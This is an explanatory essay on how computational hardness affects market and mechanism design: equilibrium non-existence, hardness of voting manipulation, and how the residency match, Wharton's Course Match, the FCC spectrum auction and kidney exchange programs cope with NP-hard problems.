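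One argument compares the task of working out what a single buyer would purchase at given prices with the task of finding the allocation with the highest welfare. In an equilibrium, where prices clear the market, the allocation has the highest possible welfare, even compared with allocations that divide goods into fractions. If the single-buyer task is easy, linear programming can compute the highest fractional welfare in polynomial time. So if every market of some type had an equilibrium, the highest welfare in those markets could also be computed in polynomial time. If computing it is NP-hard, some of those markets must have no equilibrium unless P equals NP.

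Buyers who each want one bundle fit this description. Each buyer can easily check whether her bundle costs more than it is worth to her, but winner determination for these buyers is NP-hard. Some of their markets should therefore have no equilibrium, as in this small example. Three buyers each value one pair of goods at $1: the first wants A and B, the second B and C, and the third C and A. Any two pairs overlap, so only one buyer can win. Suppose the first buyer wins. Nobody buys C, so its price must be zero. The second buyer then stays out only if B costs at least $1, and the third only if A does. But then the first buyer would have to pay at least $2 for a pair she values at $1. If the goods were divisible, each buyer could have half of her pair, for a total value of $1.50.

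In this example, a few lines of arithmetic prove the same thing as the complexity argument. The argument is more useful for types of market where nobody has yet found such an example. As Roughgarden notes, hardness results also rule out other convenient structure, such as the convexity and duality that economists often use to justify their models. A stronger computer or cleverer agents would not help, because the designer would be looking for prices that don't exist. But the argument shows only that some markets of a given type lack such prices, and there may be few of them.

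### Hardness as protection against manipulation

All these results make the designer's job harder, but in voting, as Halpern observes, complexity may help. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that with three or more candidates, every voting rule that allows any candidate to win and has no dictator sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her preferences. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested in 1989 that this matters less if voters can't work out how to exploit it. They found a voting rule for which it is NP-hard to decide whether a voter can make a chosen candidate win. Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved the same for single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices.

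Designers can add hardness to an existing voting rule. Conitzer describes a preliminary round in which candidates meet in pairs and only the winner of each pair advances to the main election. For several common rules, manipulation becomes NP-hard if voters know the pairings in advance. In the proof, each pair represents a variable in a logical formula. The two candidates in a pair are tied, so the manipulator's vote decides which one advances, and her favourite wins the main election only if these choices satisfy the formula.

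This kind of hardness is meant to limit the agents, but it guarantees only that no fast method finds every successful manipulation. A manipulator needs just one that works in her own election. Conitzer gives a method for a group of manipulators that is fast whenever the voting rule is fast to compute. The manipulators first try any votes and see who wins. Then they try ranking each of the other candidates first in turn, with that winner last, until the outcome changes. With ten candidates, they need at most ten tries.

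Suppose candidates A, B and C have 10, 9 and 3 points from the other voters, and the last voter gives 2 points to her first choice and 1 to her second. If she ranks them A, B, C, then A wins by 12 to 10. She finds a manipulation on her second try by ranking them B, C, A, which makes B win by 11 to 10.

The method succeeds whenever there are exactly two candidates the manipulators could make win and the rule satisfies a mild condition, roughly that ranking a candidate first and her rival last doesn't help the rival. In Conitzer's experiments with common voting rules, a large fraction of manipulable elections had exactly two such candidates. A designer who wanted a rule that is usually hard to manipulate would have to give up one of these properties, and votes would lose their natural meaning if ranking a candidate higher usually hurt her.

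Computational hardness gives equally weak protection against a manager who wants a committee in which no two members are at odds. Finding one is NP-hard in general, but suppose each pair of employees has an independent one-in-ten chance of being at odds. A committee of fifteen has 105 pairs, so about one committee in 64,000 would meet her requirement. A computer drawing committees at random would probably find one in less than a second.

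## How do allocation systems in use cope with hard problems?

Some allocation problems that are hard in general still need an answer by a fixed date. Researchers have published detailed results on four systems of this kind: the American residency match, Eric Budish's course-allocation mechanism, the American television spectrum auction of 2016–17, and kidney exchange. The designers of each gave something up to get answers in time.

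### Couples in the residency match

A central clearinghouse has matched new American doctors to hospitals since the 1950s. Its first algorithm was equivalent to deferred acceptance, which worked well when almost all medical graduates were men. *Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2013) reports that women's share of graduates rose from 8% in 1967–68 to 21% ten years later, and that more graduates were married to each other. The clearinghouse did not let couples rank pairs of jobs, and in the 1970s many couples looked for jobs outside it.

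Couples in the US medical residency match have been able to rank pairs of programs since 1983. Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson later designed the match's present algorithm, which more than 40 clearinghouses have used. It cannot guarantee a stable matching, because one may not exist when couples take part, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

Kojima and colleagues explain why it nevertheless works so well by studying a simpler algorithm, which first runs deferred acceptance for the single doctors. It then adds the couples one at a time, and any single doctor who loses a place applies further down her list. If anyone applies to a hospital where a member of another couple has already applied, the algorithm stops and reports failure.

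Suppose City Hospital and Lake Hospital have one place each. Iris, who is single, prefers City to Lake. Jon and Kim are a couple who will accept only one pair of jobs, Jon at City and Kim at Lake. City prefers Jon to Iris, and Lake prefers Iris to Kim. The algorithm first sends Iris to City. Jon then takes her place, Kim takes the vacancy at Lake, and Iris applies to Lake. If Lake accepted her, Jon would resign along with Kim, and City would want Iris back. The algorithm therefore stops. This market has no stable matching.

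If a third hospital has a vacancy and Iris ranks it between the other two, she goes there, the couple keep their jobs, and the matching is stable. In a large market, most displaced doctors find a vacancy before they reach a hospital that employs a member of a couple. Kojima and colleagues proved that the probability of a stable matching approaches 1 as the number of hospitals, n, grows. Their theorem requires that the number of couples grows more slowly than √n, that doctors' lists are no longer than a small multiple of log n, and that no hospital is more than a fixed number of times as popular as another.

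Clearinghouses that match couples as well as single applicants have usually found stable matchings in practice. Roth and Peranson ran several algorithms on the preferences that American doctors submitted in 1993, 1994 and 1995, and every run produced a stable matching. Peranson told Kojima and colleagues that there had been only a few failures in a decade across several dozen annual markets. Kojima and colleagues studied the clearinghouse for psychology interns, which had an average of 3,010 single applicants and 19 couples a year, and found a stable matching for all nine years from 1999 to 2007. An average of 63 single applicants a year, about 2%, missed a position they would have preferred because couples were in the market. Roth says in the Simons Foundation's *Playing With Matches* (2010) that the designers had been "more successful than we had a right to be" given the theorems then available.

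The new theorem does not fully account for this success. The residency match had about 26,000 places and 600 couples, well above √26,000, which is about 161. Couples also made up an average of 4.4% of applicants from 1992 to 2009, and the theorem does not apply if they remain a fixed share of a growing market. Itai Ashlagi, Mark Braverman and Avinatan Hassidim showed in *Stability in large matching markets with complementarities* that a stable matching is still likely if the number of couples grows more slowly than the market, even if only slightly. If the number of couples grows in proportion to the market, the risk that no stable matching exists does not vanish. A simulation by Kojima and colleagues provides better evidence for the residency match, because markets of its size had a stable matching about 95% of the time.

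The designers also gave up the guarantee that honest ranking is always a doctor's best strategy. Deferred acceptance provides that guarantee when doctors do the applying and there are no couples. With couples, a doctor may gain by lying, although Kojima and colleagues give conditions under which nobody gains much by it in a large market. The psychology clearinghouse nonetheless tells applicants that the only correct strategy is to rank the sites honestly. That is sound advice for almost everyone, but no theorem guarantees it for each applicant.

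### Course seats at business schools

Students at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School used to bid for course seats with artificial money that was worthless outside the auction. Many were dissatisfied, and in 2013 the school switched to Budish's approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, which gives students nearly equal budgets. According to *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024), several business schools have replaced bidding in this way.

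*Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the first system, which served about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses. A student gives each course a value from 0 to 100 and may add or subtract value for pairs of courses, but not for larger groups. Given a list of prices, the computer finds the best schedule each student can afford by solving an integer program, which maximizes a linear quantity over whole-number choices that satisfy linear constraints. The computer then compares demand for each course with the number of seats and tries new prices.

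For the spring of 2014, seven servers ran for 48 hours, tried 2 million price lists and solved 4.5 billion integer programs. This covered almost none of the possible price lists. Even if each course had only two possible prices, 2 million lists would be enough to try every combination for only 21 of Wharton's 351 courses.

The search still did much better than the theory guarantees. Budish's existence theorem shows that, for a market of this size, there are prices at which the squared clearing error (the squared surplus or shortage of seats in each course, summed over all courses) is at most 1,404. Rubinstein proved that finding prices that meet such a bound is PPAD-complete in general, but the average search at Wharton found them after 21 steps.

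However, a school can't put 42 students in a room with 40 chairs, so Course Match has a second stage, which raises the prices of overfull courses until none is over its limit. This leaves too many seats empty, so a third stage gives students, one at a time, 10% more money to spend on courses that still have room. The table shows how these stages changed the solution the school's administrators chose.

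| After | Squared clearing error | Seats too many or too few | Value of empty seats, as a share of all seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price search | 103 | 42 | 0.54% |
| Removing excess students | 202 | 86 | 1.13% |
| Filling empty seats | 17 | 13 | 0.02% |

(Wharton then changed some courses at the last minute and had to run the search again in less time, which raised the final loss to 0.07%.)

The repairs made budgets less equal, since students who came early in the third stage had more courses to choose from. The designers tried to avoid this by making the first search penalize overfull courses more heavily than half-empty ones, but to their surprise this produced more overfull courses. They suspect that the search usually has to pass through several bad solutions to reach a good one, and that the heavier penalty prevented this. In more than 95% of the searches, the best solution came after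 a step that increased the error.

Seats in popular courses were spread more evenly under Course Match than under the old auction. In the auction's last autumn, 32% of second-year students got none of the 20 most expensive courses, compared with 13% in Course Match's first autumn. The comparison is rough because the students and courses were different.

### A faster algorithm, and a way to cheat it

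In *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) replaced the three stages with one. Their algorithm raises the prices of all overfull courses and lowers those of courses with empty seats at the same time, even if this temporarily increases the total error. The old program had also tried changing a few prices at a time, which wasted time on real data.

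The more important change is that, at each step, the new algorithm solves an integer program to find tiny budget adjustments that bring demand as close as possible to the number of seats. For example, if 31 students can afford a course with 30 seats, the algorithm may only need to lower one student's budget by less than 1%, so that she buys her next-best schedule instead.

The new algorithm eliminated the clearing error on every real problem that Budish and colleagues tried. On one problem it did so in less than a minute, while the old algorithm had not converged after four hours. An ordinary laptop could solve the largest problem, from a business school with several thousand students and about a thousand classes, in under an hour. Such problems had previously taken a fleet of cloud servers about a day.

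Budish and colleagues proved that the problem remains PPAD-complete even when students value schedules by adding up course values, subject to timetable and degree requirements. The simple way students report their preferences therefore does not explain why real problems are solved quickly. They must be easier for some other reason, which nobody has identified.

The faster algorithm also made it possible to test whether students gain by lying. In theory, the gain from misreporting vanishes as the number of students grows, but the proof has little bearing on a real school because it assumes far more students than there are possible rankings of schedules. The number of rankings grows doubly exponentially with the number of courses. Budish and colleagues therefore wrote a program that changes the course values one student reports, runs the mechanism again and keeps any change that helps that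 student.

A search for ways to game the system found almost nothing at two of three schools. At the third, a business school with about 500 students, it found a trick that the researchers had not predicted in over a year of work on the project. Suppose Nora and Omar both want the last seat in a popular course. Nora wants a research project with her adviser even more, and that project is free and open to everyone. If Omar doesn't get the seat, he will spend his budget on a cheap course that is already full. The algorithm can avoid overfilling that course by adjusting the budgets so that Omar gets the seat.

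Under one of the algorithm's rules, no student may envy anyone who came below her in a random draw. If Nora reports her preferences honestly, this rule does not help her even if she came first, because she prefers her project to Omar's schedule. If she understates how much she values the project, the algorithm treats her as envying Omar and can no longer favour him when she ranks above him in the draw. She still gets the project because it is free. Budish and colleagues closed this loophole by adding all free courses to the other student's schedule before checking for envy.

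| Rule at the third school | Students who could gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| No envy rule | 21 | 13.5% |
| Original envy rule | 15 | 8.5% |
| Envy rule that counts free courses | 1 | 0.02% |
| Harvard Business School's draft, for comparison | 107 | 23.5% |

These figures assume that the student knows everyone else's preferences but not the outcome of the random draw. A cleverer student might find a lie that the program missed, because the program changed values only step by step and judged each change on five trial runs before checking the promising ones more carefully. The tests also assumed that students' reported preferences were their real ones. Budish and Kessler (2016) examined this problem in an experiment, described in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, and the 2023 paper cites their work for the finding that students do not report perfectly.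 Budish and Othman, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, are founding directors of the company that sells the system, so independent tests would be useful.

The ability to run such tests has already changed the assessment of the older system. The 2017 paper said that the extra money in the third stage did not affect truthfulness in large markets. The 2023 paper, which shares two authors with it, says that nobody knows whether it does.

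### Television channels

In 2016 and 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the freed spectrum to wireless companies. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) reports that the sales brought in $19.8 billion, of which $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters. Stations that kept broadcasting had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another. Deciding whether a given set of stations fits is NP-complete, because it includes the problem of colouring a graph with a limited number of colours so that no two adjacent vertices have the same colour.

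The auction quoted each station a high price and then lowered it step by step. At each price, a station could agree to sell or leave the auction and keep broadcasting. Before each price cut, software checked whether the station would still fit alongside those that had already left the auction. If not, its price stopped falling and the FCC bought the station at that price. An owner of one station only had to decide whether the current price was better than staying on the air.

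Suppose two channels remain for three stations that all interfere with one another. Staying on the air is worth $3 million to station X, $5 million to Y and $8 million to Z. As the FCC lowers the price it offers stations to go off the air, Z leaves the auction when the price falls below $8 million, and Y leaves when it falls below $5 million. Y and Z stay on the air and take both channels, so the FCC pays X about $5 million to go off the air.

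The FCC could not wait for every check to finish, because the auction required tens of thousands of them in sequence and had only minutes for each. If a check ran out of time, the FCC treated the answer as "no". In the example, suppose this happens to Y just after Z leaves. Y's price then stops at about $8 million, and X later takes the second channel. The FCC pays $3 million more and takes a more valuable station off the air, but it never promises a channel that does not exist. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) describes the same two problems, buying an unwanted station or paying too much.

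Newman and colleagues built the software, called SATFC. It translates each check into a satisfiability problem, with up to 73,187 variables and 2.9 million clauses, and runs eight algorithms on it in parallel. Another program chose these algorithms and their settings by testing many combinations on simulated auctions. The task's structure also helped, because the FCC knew in advance which stations interfere and each check added one station to a set that already fitted. SATFC could therefore start from the existing assignment and first try moving only the new station's neighbours. It could also reuse old results, because if a set of stations fits, so does every subset.

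Most checks were easy. In simulations, more than 97% of those in the main band could be settled by finding the new station a free channel without moving any other station. On a sample of 10,000 harder checks, SATFC solved 87.7% within a second and 96% within a minute. The best of 20 existing satisfiability solvers solved 80% within a minute, and two leading integer-programming solvers solved less than half.

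The few remaining checks had a large effect on cost. The table gives the averages from 20 simulated national auctions.

| Software | Checks solved, including easy ones | Extra cost compared with SATFC |
|---|---|---|
| SATFC | 99.90% | – |
| An existing solver, picoSAT | 99.77% | $987 million |
| Looking only for a free channel | 98.03% | $5.1 billion |

SATFC's developers ran these simulations with modeled station values, so the real savings could be quite different. The ranking is more reliable, since the auction cost less with SATFC than with picoSAT in every national simulation.

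The alternative, VCG, would have bought the best set of stations, but Newman and colleagues could not compute its outcome for the whole country even with several days of computing time. They could compute it for 218 stations around New York, where the descending auction with SATFC lost about 5% more broadcasting value than VCG and cost 24% less. The FCC therefore seems to have given up little by not insisting on the best set, at least if the rest of the country resembles New York.

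### Kidney exchange

A patient who needs a kidney may have a willing donor who is medically incompatible. Two such pairs can swap donors, and larger groups can exchange in a cycle. A donor may back out after their own partner has received a kidney, so hospitals usually perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time. Each pair needs two operating teams and two rooms (*Dealing with elementary paths in the Kidney Exchange Problem*, 2022), so a cycle of three pairs needs six of each. Programs therefore limit the length of cycles. *IP Solutions for International Kidney Exchange Programmes* (2019) lists limits of two pairs in France, three in Britain and Spain, and four in the Netherlands.

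If only two-way swaps are possible, or if cycles can have any length, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the largest number of transplants. If cycles are limited to three pairs, or to any larger fixed number, the problem is NP-hard because cycles compete for the same pairs. Suppose pairs 1 and 2 can swap, pairs 4 and 5 can swap, and pairs 2, 3 and 4 can form a cycle. Choosing the longest cycle first gives three transplants and blocks both swaps, while choosing the two swaps gives four.

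Kidney exchange programs use integer programming to choose which exchanges to carry out. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) gives each possible exchange c a variable x_c, which is 1 if the program carries it out and 0 if not, and a weight w_c, such as its number of transplants. The solver maximizes the sum of w_c·x_c while ensuring that each patient-donor pair takes part in at most one chosen exchange.

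Solvers can handle kidney exchange at national scale. *Approximation of barter exchanges with cycle length constraints* (2016) reports that an early solver handled a pool of 10,000 patient-donor pairs with cycles of up to three pairs. David Manlove and Gregg O'Malley found that every matching run in the British program up to October 2014 took less than a second, according to *Position-Indexed Formulations for Kidney Exchange* (2016). But running times are hard to predict, and larger pools, which are better for patients, make the problem harder. Many programs also include chains, which start with a donor who has no patient of their own. Long chains add many more possible exchanges and are more likely to break down, for example because a patient dies or a final test shows that a kidney is incompatible.

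Recent theory has not found a replacement for these solvers. *Kidney Exchange* (2025) notes that the problem stays NP-hard even for small fixed limits on the length of cycles and chains, and that Britain's National Health Service uses integer programming. It also cites an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in the number of patients who receive a kidney, which is of little help to a national program that arranges many transplants at once. Cooperation between countries does not remove the difficulty. *Complexity and Manipulation of International Kidney Exchange Programmes with Country-Specific Parameters* (2025) studies two countries that exchange kidneys in cycles of up to three pairs. In one such setting, finding the best set of exchanges is NP-hard if even one country allows cycles of three within its borders.

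Limiting cycle length also makes stability harder to achieve. A set of exchanges is stable if no group of patients would all prefer to replace it with a cycle of their own. If cycles can have any length, a stable set always exists and an efficient algorithm finds one. *Novel Integer Programming models for the stable kidney exchange problem* (2020) points out that with a limit there may be no stable set, and that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. A program that maximizes transplants avoids this second hard problem, but some patients may then prefer an exchange that it did not choose.

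Hospitals can act on such preferences. Suppose pairs 2, 3 and 4 in the example all belong to one hospital. Under the national plan of two swaps, two of its patients get transplants, but the hospital can treat all three by carrying out the cycle itself. Pairs 1 and 5 then get no transplants, and the total falls from four to three. *IP Solutions for International Kidney Exchange Programmes* reports that American hospitals often register only their hard-to-match pairs, and that most transplants took place within individual centres, outside the three national schemes. One of these schemes, the National Kidney Registry, has introduced a credit system to encourage hospitals to register their other pairs too.

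### Comparing the strategies

| System | What the designers gave up | If the method falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Residency match | A guarantee of stability | Some doctors and hospitals prefer a private deal |
| Course allocation | Exactly equal budgets | Seats stay empty, or some students get extra money |
| Spectrum auction | The best set of stations | The government pays too much |
| Kidney exchange | Long cycles and stability | A run takes longer or finds fewer transplants |

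Changing the rules can spare participants from calculating an equilibrium. The spectrum auction did this most completely, since an owner of one station never had to guess what others would do. Wharton's students no longer have to predict course prices, as they did when they bid for courses. In both cases the hard calculation moved to a central computer. This helps because the computer has everyone's reports and specialists can spend years improving its software, but participants have to trust a calculation they can't check.

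Relaxing a constraint works only if the result is tolerable. A business school can let budgets differ by a few percent, but it can't exceed the capacity of a room. Kidney programs can't safely relax their limit on cycle length. Tightening the limit to two pairs, as in France, would make the problem easy to solve, but the programs would lose every transplant that needs a longer cycle.

A powerful solver is safest when an unfinished calculation still leaves a usable answer. The spectrum auction had such an answer built in, and an integer-programming solver for kidney exchange can return the best set of exchanges it has found so far. The residency match has a less attractive fallback, which is to leave all couples unmatched and find a stable matching for everyone else. Kojima and colleagues point out that few groups could then upset the result. But those groups all include couples, and the system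 was changed because couples left it in the 1970s.

Restricting what people can report simplifies their task and speeds up each step of the calculation, but it need not make the whole problem easy. Wharton's language of course values and pairs leaves out any preference that depends on three courses together. Scotland's clearinghouse for new doctors went further, as Kojima and colleagues describe. It asked each member of a couple for a separate ranking, then combined the two using a table of which jobs are close enough together. A couple could not say, for example, that one of them would accept a worse job only in a particular city. Péter Biró and Robert Irving showed that deciding whether a stable matching exists is hard even in a special case of the Scottish market, where all hospitals rank doctors by the same exam score. In their simulations, a stable matching usually existed if there were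 few couples.

Better software can reduce the losses from unsolved checks and empty seats. It could not have kept couples in a match that ignored their preferences, and it gives hospitals no reason to register patient-donor pairs they can treat on their own.
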